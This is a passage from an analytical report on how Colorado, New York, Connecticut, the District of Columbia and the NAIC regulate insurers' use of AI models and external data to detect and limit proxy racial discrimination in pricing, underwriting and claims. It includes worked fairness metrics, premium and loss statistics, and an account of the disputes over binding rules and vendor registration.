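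The bulletins state only that the Division has not yet adopted a testing rule and give no reason for the delay. The fullest public account of its progress is the Colorado Department of Regulatory Agencies' January 2026 presentation to legislators, *Department of Regulatory Agencies SMART Act Hearing* (2026). The Division reported that it was still meeting with insurers, consumer advocates and companies that sell models. Car insurers had proposed a testing framework, and some had supplied detailed pricing and underwriting data so that the Division could "begin developing" its own test. Work on a test for car insurance was therefore at an early stage more than four years after the law took effect. The presentation did not mention a new draft for life insurance or a target date for any line of insurance.

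Insurers and actuaries give mostly technical reasons for the difficulty. Their criticisms of the 2023 draft are largely right but explain only part of the delay. The Division could have fixed several flaws in a few months by comparing each group with White customers, allowing a tolerance for changes in coefficients, and specifying one set of census data. It is harder to settle what insurers may justify by pointing to losses, because the answer determines how many of them will fail the test. Consumer Reports wanted the law to end practices that treat people differently by race, even indirectly, while the actuaries start from the principle that premiums should follow expected costs. A test has to favor one of these views, and the statute's phrase "reasonable correlation" can support either.

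Capacity probably matters too. The Division has about 121 full-time positions for all its work, including a reinsurance program for health insurers and efforts to keep home insurance available. The federal government has also opposed disparate impact since 2025, so any test based on group averages is more likely to draw a lawsuit. Neither pressure has stopped rulemaking elsewhere in the state government. Colorado's attorney general has proposed that rules under SB 26-189, a separate, broader law on automated decisions, take effect on January 1, 2027, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026).

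### What the reports have shown

By January 2026, life insurers had filed two annual reports each, and car and health insurers had filed their first progress reports. The public knows almost nothing about what these reports contain, because the statute makes everything an insurer submits confidential. Journalists can't obtain it through the state's open records law, and customers can't use it in a lawsuit. The commissioner may publish combined or anonymized data, but the presentation to legislators included none. It did not give the number of insurers that use ECDIS or identify any model that an insurer had changed.

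For the first few years, the legislature required the Division's annual report to describe any changes in insurance rates caused by the law, but that requirement expired on July 1, 2025, before car insurers had filed anything.

Even the Division may not learn much about discrimination from these filings. An officer signs the annual report to confirm that the insurer complies with the regulation, but can do so truthfully even if the insurer has never compared how its model treats Black and White customers. The report must cover thirteen parts of the insurer's governance framework in no more than ten pages, including an executive summary. The Division can request the underlying documents, including the inventory of models, and investigate any model it finds there. These powers are more than most regulators had when Allstate's retention models spread, and they would address the complaint of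 Louisiana's chief actuary that regulators did not know the models' names.

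## New York, Connecticut and the District of Columbia, 2019 to 2024

Colorado's legislature left the regulator to choose a test, and the regulator has not yet chosen one. Three other jurisdictions acted without a common rule. New York told insurers to test their own models, Connecticut asked them to sign a statement that they were obeying the law, and the District of Columbia did the testing itself.

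### New York's two letters

New York's Department of Financial Services began investigating life insurers' underwriting in 2017. The investigation led to Circular Letter No. 1 of January 2019, according to Faegre Baker Daniels' *New York Takes the Lead on Insurers’ Use of Big Data*. A circular letter is New York's version of a bulletin. Mayer Brown's *An Unconventional Circular Letter* (2019) says the department was the first U.S. regulator to set specific requirements for unconventional outside data in financial services.

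The letter put the burden of proof on the insurer. A life insurer should not use outside data or a model unless it can establish independently that neither relies on prohibited criteria and that the resulting underwriting is not unfairly discriminatory (Locke Lord, 2019). Legal Aid DC (2026), which wants the District to copy this approach, notes that an insurer can't rely solely on a vendor's assurances or excuse itself because the vendor's model is proprietary.

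Circular Letter No. 7, which the department adopted on July 11, 2024, explains in much more detail how an insurer should check for discrimination. It applies to all insurers authorized in New York, including health maintenance organizations, and does not follow the NAIC's model bulletin on AI, according to Locke Lord. But it covers only underwriting and pricing (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2024, *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance*), so it does not apply to a model that flags suspicious claims, which Colorado's statute would cover.

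The assessment has three steps:

1. The insurer checks whether its data or model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it finds none, it can stop.
2. If there is such an effect, the insurer looks for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. Without one, it must change how it uses the data or model.
3. If there is an explanation, the insurer must still search for a less discriminatory variable or method that would reasonably meet its business needs, and document the search.

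An insurer that finds no alternative must search again at least once a year, according to Mayer Brown (2024).

These steps resemble the way courts decide disparate impact cases, except that the insurer carries out all of them. The insurer, rather than the plaintiff, looks for a less discriminatory alternative, and although it has the data, it also has the least reason to find one.

The third step, the search for alternatives, sets New York apart. Willkie (2024), commenting on the draft, contrasted it with the rules of other regulators, which prohibit only unfairly discriminatory outcomes. A legal analysis on JD Supra objects that the step lets the department challenge pricing that is lawful and actuarially sound. That description is fair, and the step is probably meant to do this, since a search for alternatives would be pointless if a good explanation were always enough.

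How strict this step is depends on what "reasonably" means. In the earlier two-ZIP-code example, the discrimination-free prices narrow the gap between the groups but match customers' expected costs less closely. One insurer could decide that they reasonably meet its needs, while another could reject them as too inaccurate. If an alternative has to predict claims equally well, many searches for one will fail, as the Federal Trade Commission's search for a better credit score did.

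### Six metrics and no threshold

The January 2024 draft encouraged insurers to use several statistical metrics and named six, which Mondaq lists. A hypothetical example illustrates four of them. An insurer approves 400 of 500 applications from a protected group (80%) and 1,800 of 2,000 from a control group, which is used for comparison (90%).

| Metric | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse impact ratio | Protected group's approval rate ÷ control group's: 80% ÷ 90% | 0.89 |
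| Denial odds ratio | Protected group's denials per approval ÷ control group's: (100 ÷ 400) ÷ (200 ÷ 1,800) | 2.25 |
| Standardized mean difference | Gap in average outcomes ÷ standard deviation: 0.10 ÷ 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Z-test | Gap ÷ the standard error expected if both groups had the same approval rate: 0.10 ÷ 0.016 | 6.2 |

This insurer's adverse impact ratio of 0.89 would pass the four-fifths rule from employment law, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The odds ratio for the same decisions is 2.25, which looks much worse. The two ratios differ because most people are approved, so a modest drop in approvals, from 90% to 80%, doubles the share of people denied. When approvals are very common, even a large difference in denial rates has little effect on the adverse impact ratio. If an insurer approved 98% of the control group, it could deny the protected group at more than ten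 times the control group's rate and still pass.

The standardized mean difference is more useful for premiums because it shows whether a gap in average price is large compared with the ordinary spread of prices. A z-test shows only whether chance could explain a gap in approval rates, and a t-test does the same for averages such as premiums. With a tenth as many applicants and the same approval rates, the z-score falls to 1.95, just below the usual cutoff of 1.96. Small insurers could therefore pass too easily, as they could under Colorado's draft.

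The two remaining metrics concern individual variables. A marginal effect is the change in an applicant's chance of denial when one variable changes slightly and the others stay the same. An analysis of the drivers of disparity attributes the gap to particular variables. For instance, the insurer could rerun its model with home ownership set to the same value for everyone. If the approval gap shrank from ten points to four, home ownership would account for six of those points, though that alone wouldn't make it a proxy. None of the six metrics requires claims data, so the insurer considers losses only at the second step, when it explains the gap.

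Insurers, trade associations, advisory firms and universities were among those that commented on the draft, according to Workforce Bulletin. The final text follows the draft closely (Alston & Bird, 2024), but one of the department's responses to the comments gave insurers a good deal of freedom. Commenters had argued that commercial and group life insurance may not affect consumers directly. The department answered that insurers should take a risk-based approach and that it was "up to insurers to determine the appropriate sufficiency thresholds and standards of proof" (quoted in Debevoise's *NYDFS Adopts Final Circular on Use of AI or External Data*, 2024). In the example above, an insurer that used the adverse impact ratio with a threshold of 0.8 could stop at the first step, while one that used the odds ratio would probably have to continue.

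The letter is guidance, but it signals the department's enforcement priorities, according to Hinshaw's *NYSDFS Issues Final Circular for Insurers on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). To penalize an insurer, the department would have to show a violation of the insurance law itself. That should be easy if a model uses race directly, but harder if the insurer has a sound actuarial explanation and only skipped the search for alternatives. The department would then need a court to agree that the statutes require such a search.

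In September 2026, New York officials proposed requiring insurers to get approval before any increase in private car insurance rates, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Proposes Rule to Require Prior Approval* (2026). If the rule takes effect, state regulators could ask for an insurer's test results before customers pay the higher price.

### Connecticut's certification

Connecticut asked much less of insurers. In April 2021 its Insurance Department reminded them that their use of "Big Data" had to comply with anti-discrimination laws. The notice followed recommendations from the department's Advisory Council on Consumer Data, according to the Connecticut Insurance Department's *Commissioner Mais Reminds Insurers to Avoid Discriminatory Practices with Big Data* (2021).

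A year later the Connecticut Insurance Department issued an updated notice, *Technology and Big Data Use Notice* (2022). Insurers had to complete, sign and email a data certification to the department by September 1, 2022, and every year after that. Debevoise's *Connecticut Requires Non-Discrimination Certifications from Insurers Using AI* (2022) says the requirement applied to insurers domiciled in Connecticut, although the department addressed its reminder the following July to "All Insurers." If Debevoise is right, a company based in another state could sell policies in Connecticut without submitting the certification.

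The notice made insurers responsible for data and models they bought from vendors. It listed topics including whether insurers kept an inventory of their models, ranked them by risk and checked their technical quality. But it did not prescribe a test for discrimination or define a proxy. An executive could sign in good faith on the grounds that the company did not collect data on race, the same defense insurers had offered against ProPublica's study.

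The more useful part of the notice was the department's statement that it could require insurers, vendors, model developers and rating bureaus to provide the data used to build any model in a rate, form or underwriting filing. Regulators can use that power to check a model themselves rather than rely on the insurer's certification. The department also attached sample questions for examinations.

On February 26, 2024, after the certification had come due twice, the Connecticut Insurance Department replaced the notice with Bulletin MC-25, which largely adopts the NAIC's model bulletin. CBIA's *CID Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin* (2024) asks in its title whether this was "A Softer Stance on Data?" Connecticut has since joined the NAIC's pilot of common examination questions.

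### The District's own study

In the District of Columbia, the Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (DISB) collected the data and had it tested. It had already examined some car insurers' models and concluded that they worked as intended, but it could not tell whether they were unintentionally biased. In 2020 Commissioner Karima Woods set up a committee on equity in financial services, whose staff questioned the use of credit scores, education, occupation, home ownership and marital status in pricing. They found that the data needed to study the issue was not generally available.

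DISB hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm led by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. ORCAA had also helped Colorado's regulators carry out SB 21-169. All 23 companies that sold private car insurance in the District had to supply data on quotes, premiums and losses for 2019 to 2021, according to DISB (2024). The department published a draft in May 2024 and the final report that November, more than two years after its first public hearing on the project.

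DISB's report, *Evaluating Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance*, concentrates on policies that cover one driver and one vehicle, which make up 64% of car policies in the District. ORCAA estimated race with BIFSG, the method in Colorado's draft, and labeled each person with the most probable race. It used the same method for every company's customers, so no company could choose the one that made its results look best. Errors in the labels could still make the measured gaps too large or too small.

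White drivers paid an average of $705 a year, Asian and Pacific Islander drivers $722, Hispanic drivers $849 and Black drivers $1,031. Black drivers paid $326, or 46%, more than white drivers. The District has long prohibited insurers from pricing by territory, the practice at the center of ProPublica's study, so territorial pricing can't explain the gap directly.

Quotes showed a similar pattern. Agents' prices were lower than those from other sales channels, and the racial gap was smaller, but Black consumers were less likely to get quotes through agents. The quote data were noisy because companies produce quotes at different stages and from different information.

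For the losses, ORCAA could match claims with premiums for 237,595 policies from 2019 and 2020:

| Group | Average premium | Average loss | Losses per dollar of premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | $710 | $256 | $0.36 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | $735 | $280 | $0.38 |
| Hispanic | $859 | $370 | $0.43 |
| Black | $1,024 | $612 | $0.60 |

Black drivers paid 1.44 times as much in premiums as white drivers, but insurers paid out 2.38 times as much on Black drivers' policies. In dollars, the gap in losses ($355) was also larger than the gap in premiums. Insurers' trade groups took this as vindication, and the American Property Casualty Insurance Association said that any group with higher premiums also had more accidents and claims, according to Carrier Management (2024). Douglas Heller of the Consumer Federation of America said the report "should spur changes in the District," in the federation's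 *Landmark Washington Report on Unintentional Bias Finds Racial Premium Gap* (2024).

The loss figures are strong evidence against the claim that insurers overcharge Black drivers as a group. They don't rule out proxy discrimination, because a group's premiums can be lower than the cost of insuring it even when prices include a large proxy effect, as in the two-ZIP-code example. DISB overstates its case when it writes that there is "no evidence" that Black and Hispanic drivers are "more accident prone," since its own data show more at-fault accidents and more claims. The report gives better reasons to doubt that driving behavior is the whole explanation. Wealthier drivers can pay for small repairs without filing a claim, and they are more likely to have off-street parking and better roads. The police may also enforce traffic laws unevenly.

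### What the $271 gap measures

ORCAA then checked how much of the premium gap it could explain with factors that DISB considered acceptable. Controlling for driver age, driving record, vehicle age and several other characteristics reduced the gap from about $326 to $271.

The report acknowledges that the remaining $271 must come from factors missing from the analysis. Race is not in any insurer's rating plan, so a regression that included every rating factor would explain the whole gap. The $271 is therefore not a measure of bias. The missing factors probably include credit scores, home ownership, education and discounts for buying several policies, which DISB did not collect or analyze. DISB also lacked the value of each car. The size of the unexplained gap thus depends largely on which factors the regulator is willing to count as explanations.

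The department would have needed those factors and a model of losses to find a proxy effect by the Federal Trade Commission's method. But it did not request detailed information about the companies' models, and its claims records were too short to include most drivers' histories. Neither DISB nor ORCAA audited the data that insurers supplied.

DISB asked insurers about their practices, and none indicated that they had checked whether a rating factor was correlated with race before using it. New York's letters call for such checks.

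### A balancing test

The report proposed a "balancing test" for factors that predict losses but also correlate with race, and DISB published a version in January 2026. It is one of three "sieves." A factor passes the first if there is a rational explanation of how it relates to risk, as there is for a driving record. The second lets through certain factors that insurers have used historically. The balancing test is for the rest, and it uses a ratio:

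balance = information the factor adds about risk ÷ share of the premium gap the factor would explain

As an invented example, suppose mileage improves predictions by 6% and would explain 4% of the gap, while home ownership improves them by 2% and would explain 20%. The ratios are 1.5 and 0.1, so mileage looks much better. DISB has not said what ratio would be acceptable.

In June NAMIC (2026), a trade association for mutual insurers, urged DISB to withdraw the test or revise it substantially. Its best argument is that the result can depend on the order in which the department tests the factors. If credit scores and home ownership carry much of the same information, whichever is tested first will appear to account for most of the prediction and most of the gap. In May the American Academy of Actuaries (2026) objected that the top and bottom of the ratio are not comparable, and recommended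 weighing them qualitatively. The actuaries also wanted DISB to test every factor, including those that seem intuitive, centrally and with data from the whole industry. They argued that insurers testing themselves could get inconsistent results and that small companies might lack the data and staff, criticisms that also apply to New York's approach.

The ratio's more basic weakness is that, like other disparity tests, it doesn't distinguish a factor that stands in for race from one that measures a cause of accidents.

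Legal Aid DC supports a balancing test but opposes exempting historical factors, because insurers and banks also used redlining for decades. It wants the District to replace that exemption with rules modeled on New York's 2019 letter and to require insurers to show that no less-discriminatory alternative would predict about as well.

DISB has also drafted a telematics bill. According to an April letter from the American Academy of Actuaries (2026), an insurer would discriminate by proxy under the bill if it used a factor whose correlation with a protected trait was strong enough to cause a disparate impact. The Academy notes that the bill has no numerical threshold. The definition is broader than Prince and Schwarcz's because it doesn't depend on why the factor predicts losses.

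The department is planning a second study, of claims at the District's ten largest car insurers from 2022 to 2024. The draft data request may repeat a mistake from the first study. In April, NAMIC (2026) noted that the draft left out premiums and rating variables such as credit scores, without which the results would be hard to interpret. The American Academy of Actuaries (2026) read the draft as covering only policies with claims, which would prevent the department from calculating how often drivers have claims. Both criticisms are sound. But NAMIC also wants insurers to replace customers' names and addresses with coded identifiers and a broad location such as a census tract. That would protect privacy, but the department could no longer run BIFSG.

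### Who tests and who sees the result

| | New York | Connecticut, 2022 to 2024 | District of Columbia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the test | Each insurer, with its own thresholds | The notice prescribed no test | A consultant for the department |
| Who sees the result | The insurer, and the department if it examines the company | The department received a signed form | The public sees totals for the market; company data stay confidential |
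| What follows from a gap | The insurer must explain it and look for an alternative | The notice did not specify | Possible new filing rules or legislation |

Only the District has produced results that outsiders can criticize, and critics have already identified flaws that DISB could fix in its next study. New York is the only one of the three that tells insurers what to do about a gap. The weakness of its approach is that companies decide how large a gap must be before it counts, and outsiders can't see what thresholds they have chosen.

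No insurer is publicly known to have changed a model because of any of these efforts. In New York and Connecticut, a company could have done so without anyone outside finding out. In the District, insurers had little reason to change their models. DISB told them at the outset, in *Initiative to Evaluate Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance*, that the results would not decide the review of any rate proposal and that the department would not publish data about individual companies.

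## The model bulletin and the dispute over binding rules, 2020 to 2026

While New York, Connecticut and the District of Columbia developed their own approaches, the NAIC was looking for wording on AI that all the states could accept. It started in 2020 with principles that encouraged insurers to avoid proxy discrimination. The model bulletin it adopted in 2023 does not address proxy discrimination, and commissioners have since disagreed about whether to follow it with a binding law.

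### From principles to a bulletin

The NAIC adopted its principles on AI in August 2020. It modeled them on the Organization for Economic Co-operation and Development's AI principles, which 42 countries, including the United States, had adopted. According to *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over ‘bias’* (Hilton, 2023), regulators added a passage urging insurers to guard actively against proxy discrimination. Insurers were also supposed to monitor their AI systems and correct unintended harmful consequences.

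The principles were guidance, and the NAIC spent the next three years working out what to ask of insurers in practice. Kathleen Birrane, then Maryland's insurance commissioner, chaired the committee responsible and was the bulletin's main author. She said in an interview in *Switching Sides* (Hilton, 2025) that a bulletin covering proxy discrimination would never have passed because of "a fundamental disagreement among regulators as to that concept." The commissioners had endorsed the phrase in 2020 without agreeing on what it meant.

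The committee also argued over the word "bias." An earlier draft defined it, but the committee removed the definition after insurers objected that no legislature had used the term in this way, according to Sidley's *Regulatory Update*. The word still appeared in five places, which the committee debated on December 1, 2023, three days before the final vote. Lindsey Klarkowski of NAMIC, the trade association for mutual insurers, said these uses created a standard with no basis in the laws the bulletin was supposed to interpret. Birny Birnbaum, the consumer advocate who had criticized the Federal Trade Commission's study of credit scores, suggested replacing "bias" with "unfair discrimination" each time.

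Birnbaum's wording would have answered Klarkowski's legal objection, since insurance statutes use the term "unfair discrimination." But the wording made regulators uncomfortable. Doug Ommen, Iowa's commissioner, preferred to delete "bias" because regulators did not agree on what it was. He also doubted that they could yet identify some of the unintentional effects of models. The committee kept "bias" in all five places and sent the text on, with Iowa abstaining.

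An insurer can therefore choose which kind of bias to look for. Statisticians call a model biased if its predictions are systematically too high or too low. In the two-ZIP-code example, the "unaware" prices match the average cost in each ZIP code exactly, so an insurer that checked only for statistical bias would find none, even though $240 of the $340 price difference is a proxy effect.

### What the bulletin expects of insurers

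The adopted text takes the position that existing insurance law applies to an insurer's decisions whether or not it uses AI to make them (NAIC 2023). Each state fills in citations to its own statutes on unfair trade practices, claims handling, corporate governance, property and casualty rates, and market conduct.

The bulletin defines the technology broadly but the harm narrowly. An "AI System" is any machine-based system whose outputs, such as predictions, influence decisions, and the definition of a "Predictive Model" seems to cover an ordinary generalized linear model. The harm that insurers should guard against, an "Adverse Consumer Outcome," is a decision that hurts a consumer "in a manner that violates" existing standards. If a state's law permits a price because claims data support it, that price cannot be an adverse outcome under the bulletin, however large its proxy effect.

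The bulletin's main expectation is that every insurer licensed in the state will have a written program for governing its AI systems, called an AIS Program. The program should cover every stage from product design to fraud detection, so it applies to claims models, which New York's 2024 letter does not cover. The last part lists what an examiner may ask to see, and the list largely matches the program's contents.

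| Subject | What the program should cover | What an examiner may request |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Senior managers who answer to the board; policies, training and internal audits | The written program and evidence that the insurer follows it |
| Models | An inventory, documentation and checks for drift | The inventory and, for a model under examination, its data, techniques and thresholds |
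| Testing | Validation, with retesting "as necessary" | Records of validation, testing and audits |
| Vendors | Checks on the vendor before purchase, and audit rights where available | Records of those checks, contracts and any audits |
| Consumers | Notice that the insurer uses AI systems | Any other information the department considers relevant |

How strict these controls should be depends on the insurer's own assessment of the risk to consumers. The insurer should consider the kind of decision involved, how much harm an unlawful decision could do, how far humans take part, how well it can explain the result to the customer, and how much it relies on outside firms. This approach makes sense for a text that applies to both a small farm mutual and a national car insurer, but it also lets a company justify light controls by rating its own risk as low, and leaves an examiner who disagrees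 with no fixed standard to cite.

The language on discrimination testing is weaker still. Departments "encourage" insurers to develop methods of testing for errors, bias and potential unfair discrimination. An insurer "should consider" describing how it detects unfair discrimination by predictive models when it designs its governance framework. The bulletin's examples of validation concern accuracy, such as comparing a model's performance on new data with its performance during development. A model that uses a proxy for a protected trait can pass those checks because the proxy helps it predict accurately.

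Even these expectations are formally optional. Insurers may show that they comply with the law through "alternative means," and the NAIC says it does not intend to prescribe specific practices or documents. The examination list probably matters more in practice. An examiner can ask about any model even if the insurer has no AIS Program, which gives insurers a reason to keep an inventory of their models. The departments already had the power to ask, but most had never told insurers what records to have ready.

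The bulletin sets no test or threshold for discrimination and does not define "proxy". It does not require an insurer to send anything to the department unless the department asks, whereas Colorado's regulation requires an annual report. It sets no deadline for writing an AIS Program and gives customers no right to have a person review an automated decision.

### Half the states

The most recent adoption map from NAIC (2026) shows that 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin by May 1, 2026, most of them within about a year.

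| Period | Jurisdictions that adopted the bulletin | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2024 | Alaska, New Hampshire, Nevada, Connecticut, Vermont, Illinois, Rhode Island | 7 |
| April to June 2024 | Pennsylvania, Kentucky, Maryland, Washington, District of Columbia, Nebraska | 13 |
| July to September 2024 | Virginia, Arkansas, Michigan, West Virginia | 17 |
| October to December 2024 | Iowa, Oklahoma, Massachusetts, North Carolina | 21 |
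| January to March 2025 | Delaware, New Jersey, Wisconsin | 24 |
| April to December 2025 | Hawaii | 25 |
| January to April 2026 | None | 25 |

Four more states have their own rules or guidance: Texas (2020), California (2022), Colorado (2023) and New York (2024). The other 22 have neither adopted the bulletin nor issued anything of their own. They include Florida, whose commissioner, Michael Yaworsky, chairs the NAIC committee in charge of AI, and North Dakota, whose commissioner, Jon Godfread, was the NAIC's president in 2025. Iowa, which had abstained in committee, adopted the bulletin in November 2024.

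The NAIC's data security model law also deals with technology but, unlike the bulletin, needs a legislature to enact it. The NAIC adopted the model in 2017, and more than eight years later 28 jurisdictions had passed versions of its section on reporting cyberattacks to regulators, according to the minutes and attachments in NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2026). The bulletin reached nearly as many jurisdictions in two years. It also spread faster than the states' bulletins on price optimization.

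The main advantage the NAIC gained by choosing a bulletin was speed, but adoption almost stopped after March 2025, at about half the states. A commissioner can adopt the bulletin with just a signature, so waiting for legislatures cannot explain the delay. The remaining commissioners either see little use for the text or don't want it. A model law can also move fairly quickly when lawmakers want it. Twenty-seven states passed something close to the legislators' act on credit scoring within four years.

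A binding law does not guarantee uniform rules either. States amended the data security law so much that the NAIC now wants to build an online portal with a single form to cover all the variations in how insurers must report an attack. The portal's sponsors say these variations have made the law harder to pass in the remaining states.

The bulletin probably reaches further than the number of adopting states suggests. It applies to every insurer licensed in an adopting state, wherever the company is based, and a national insurer will hold a license in at least one of the 25 jurisdictions. Insurers could use different credit models in states with strict disclosure rules, but it would make little sense to run an AI oversight committee only for Vermont customers. Companies that sell only in the 22 states without guidance can ignore the bulletin, and regulators there have made no equivalent public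 commitment to ask about models.

Counting enforcement cases would be a poor way to judge the bulletin. As with New York's letters, a department can penalize an insurer only for violating a statute, and the bulletin might never come up in the case. A missing AIS Program would matter mainly as evidence that the insurer had been careless.

At a working group meeting in April 2026, regulators were still discussing how they might "operationalize" the bulletin, according to Hilton (2026), in *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*. Dorothy Andrews, an actuary and data scientist at the NAIC, opened the discussion. One idea was a standard "model card," a short summary of how a model works, what data it uses and what risks it poses. Regulators were also developing four levels of risk, from low to unacceptable, to decide which systems needed closer examination.

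A presenter's example shows the limits of such paperwork. If the police write more speeding tickets in some neighborhoods because they patrol them more heavily, a model that uses tickets will treat the drivers there as riskier. No mathematical check of the insurer's data would reveal this. A model card would show the regulator that the model used tickets, but someone would still have to think to ask why some neighborhoods had more of them.

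### Whether to write a law

On May 15, 2025, the NAIC's Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group asked for comments on whether it should draft a model law on AI. It received 33 written responses by the end of June, from insurance departments, consumer representatives, health care providers, trade groups, technology companies and consultants. In August, speakers from 15 organizations commented in person. According to the minutes in NAIC's *2025 Fall National Meeting* (2025), the group's chair, Pennsylvania commissioner Michael Humphreys, said he had never stated that the group would write a law, only that asking the question was the natural next step after the principles, the bulletin and surveys of insurers.

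On September 29, the commissioners disagreed about the next step. *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers* (Hilton, 2025) reports that Colorado's Michael Conway called it "vitally important" to move ahead with a model law or regulation. He warned that other state agencies and the federal government would act if insurance regulators did not. Ommen thought binding rules might be needed eventually but were premature. He wanted regulators to first learn what insurers were doing, using the bulletin and a planned set of examination questions now called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement.

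Ommen's argument is reasonable given Colorado's experience. The state legislated first and then could not settle on a test, partly because its regulators lacked data on insurers' models. But the same argument could justify waiting indefinitely. Peter Kochenburger, a law professor who represents consumers at the NAIC, objected that AI changes so quickly that regulators could always call a rule premature. The case for waiting would be stronger if the NAIC had said what it needed to learn and by when.

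Insurers' trade groups oppose a general AI law mainly because they think existing law already covers what matters. If a model produces an unfairly discriminatory rate or an improper claim denial, the commissioner can act under the same statutes that would apply if an employee had done it. The groups also argue that insurers use many kinds of AI in different lines of business, so one set of rules would not suit every use.

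The argument that existing law is enough for AI is most convincing for claims. State laws already forbid insurers to deny claims without a reasonable investigation, and a company that let a model do so would be breaking them. For pricing, the argument assumes that existing law is adequate, which is the point in dispute. Most states allow insurers to use a variable that predicts losses unless the legislature has banned it. The advocates complain that this permits proxy discrimination, and applying the same law to AI would not change that.

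NCOIL, the association of state legislators behind the credit scoring act, introduced its own model law in 2025, taken from a bill that had failed in Florida. Only a "qualified human professional" could decide to deny all or part of a claim. That person would first have to check the accuracy of any AI output, and the insurer would have to keep detailed records of that person's actions. Several trade associations told NCOIL in a joint letter that the model law was premature and took a one-size-fits-all approach.

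The proposal is easy to understand and, at least in principle, to enforce. It does not cover pricing or underwriting, and its value for claims depends on whether the human review is real. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a company that rates insurers' financial strength, told the NAIC working group in August 2026 that a reviewer needs enough information, time and authority to question a system's result. An adjuster who must clear a hundred denials in a morning cannot question each result properly, but could still produce records of the review.

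Human review can also make decisions worse. At an NAIC meeting the same week, Yaworsky described a health insurer that compared its usual claims process with an almost fully automated one and found the automated one more accurate. Most people he had discussed it with still preferred substantial human involvement, even if it led to worse outcomes. Legislators may reasonably act on that preference, but satisfying it is a different aim from reducing errors.

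As of the latest public accounts, neither proposal had moved far. NCOIL planned to take up its model again in November 2025. In its August 2026 report to its parent committee, the NAIC working group described progress on the Supplement and did not mention a model law. Ommen was by then one of its two vice chairs, and his approach has prevailed at the NAIC for now.

### "Obey the law"

Consumer advocates say the bulletin has almost no substance. Birnbaum told Hilton that its key message to insurers is "obey the law," and that after years of work the NAIC had failed to tell them how. This criticism is accurate about discrimination but unfair about inventories, vendor contracts and board responsibility, where the bulletin is more specific than anything most states had before.

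Birnbaum also argued that proxy discrimination should be easy to address because it is wrong under both of insurance law's standards, as the variable stands in for a protected trait and misstates the individual customer's risk. The ZIP code example partly supports this, because a group 2 customer in A pays $320 more than their expected cost. But the insurer's price for A still equals the average cost of its customers there, and that average is what a rate filing normally shows. To see the error, a regulator needs data on group membership that most insurers don't have. Colorado's experience suggests that proxy discrimination is not easy to address even where the legislature has ordered regulators to act.

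Critics blame the bulletin's weakness on the industry's influence. Birnbaum noted that Birrane left the law firm DLA Piper to become insurance commissioner and returned four years later to lead its U.S. insurance regulatory practice. He accused her of stopping or slowing work "on virtually every front." Birrane answered that she had a successful practice before she took the job and had stayed two years longer than planned because she cared about the work. A Republican governor had appointed her, and his Democratic successor asked her to stay.

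The consumer group Public Citizen made a broader charge when it picketed the NAIC's summer 2025 meeting in Minneapolis. *Regulators defend close relationships with industry* (Hilton, 2025) reports that the group brought a petition with more than 4,300 signatures and asked every commissioner to sign an anti-corruption pledge. The pledge would have barred signers from accepting gifts, meals, travel or campaign contributions, negotiating for jobs while in office, and lobbying for two years afterward. No commissioner signed. Public Citizen's climate program ran the campaign, which was not primarily about AI.

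The NAIC replied that its members follow their states' ethics laws and the NAIC's conflict of interest policy. That policy does not stop a commissioner from leaving office and immediately lobbying former colleagues. The issue was still in dispute on December 4, 2026, when the NAIC complained in a statement carried by Targeted News Service that coverage of its latest meeting had sensationalized "meeting and hospitality details."

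Insurers had a documented influence on the text. The committee deleted the definition of "bias" because insurers objected to it. There is much less evidence that Birrane or anyone else weakened the bulletin in the hope of a job. Her explanation, that the commissioners disagreed and she needed their votes, fits Ommen's public objections and Iowa's abstention. It is also compatible with industry influence, since lobbying may have helped shape some commissioners' views.

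Birrane's explanation also suggests a drawback of working by consensus. She wanted to "put a stake in the ground" and show the industry and the federal government that the states were dealing with AI, much as the states had answered Congress with the accreditation program in the 1990s. To do that quickly, she needed a text that few commissioners would oppose. Yet 22 states have adopted neither this text nor rules of their own, so leaving out the contentious parts did not produce a national standard. A stronger bulletin might have attracted fewer states, but those that wanted stronger rules would have had common wording to adopt.

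### Models from firms the states do not license

A commissioner's power over an insurer comes mainly from control of the insurer's license. Many of the models that insurers use come from data and software companies that hold no such license. The commissioner can ask the insurer how a purchased model works, but the insurer may be unable to answer because the vendor treats the details as a trade secret and withholds them from customers.

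The problem is largest in property and casualty rate filings. Michael McKenney of Pennsylvania's insurance department told a meeting in August 2026 that his state receives about 7,000 such filings, and that insurers don't have access to the vendors' data sets and model details. Under the bulletin, insurers are supposed to negotiate audit rights and a promise from vendors to cooperate with regulators, "where appropriate and available." A large insurer may get those terms, but a small one buying a standard product often has to accept the vendor's contract.

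Imsirovic pointed out that when a vendor updates a model, an insurer's system can behave differently even though the insurer has changed nothing. If many insurers depend on the same vendor, one mistake can affect all of them at once, while each knows only about its own contract. Under state-by-state oversight, regulators can miss this shared risk too, because each department sees the model in separate filings from separate companies.

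States have improvised ways to handle data and model vendors. In Iowa, vendors have been filing as "advisory organizations," a category meant for bodies that, for example, pool insurers' loss data. Ommen said that they are not really advisory organizations, so he must decide whether to revoke their registration, make them withdraw, or find some alternative. Arizona recently created a category for data and model vendors. Other states let unlicensed vendors submit informational filings through the NAIC's electronic system. According to Vermont's Mary Block, the NAIC took up the issue after insurers and vendors complained that states had no uniform approach.

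### The proposed registry

An NAIC working group chaired by Jason Lapham of Colorado adopted definitions of data and model vendors in September 2025, according to NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2025). The group published a first draft of a regulatory framework that December. A key requirement, according to Foley's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update*, was that vendors register with state insurance departments before insurers could use their products. The group received 23 comment letters, most of which asked for an approach based more on risk and outcomes. By March 2026 it had agreed to start with a registry and to cover only pricing and underwriting at first, according to NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026).

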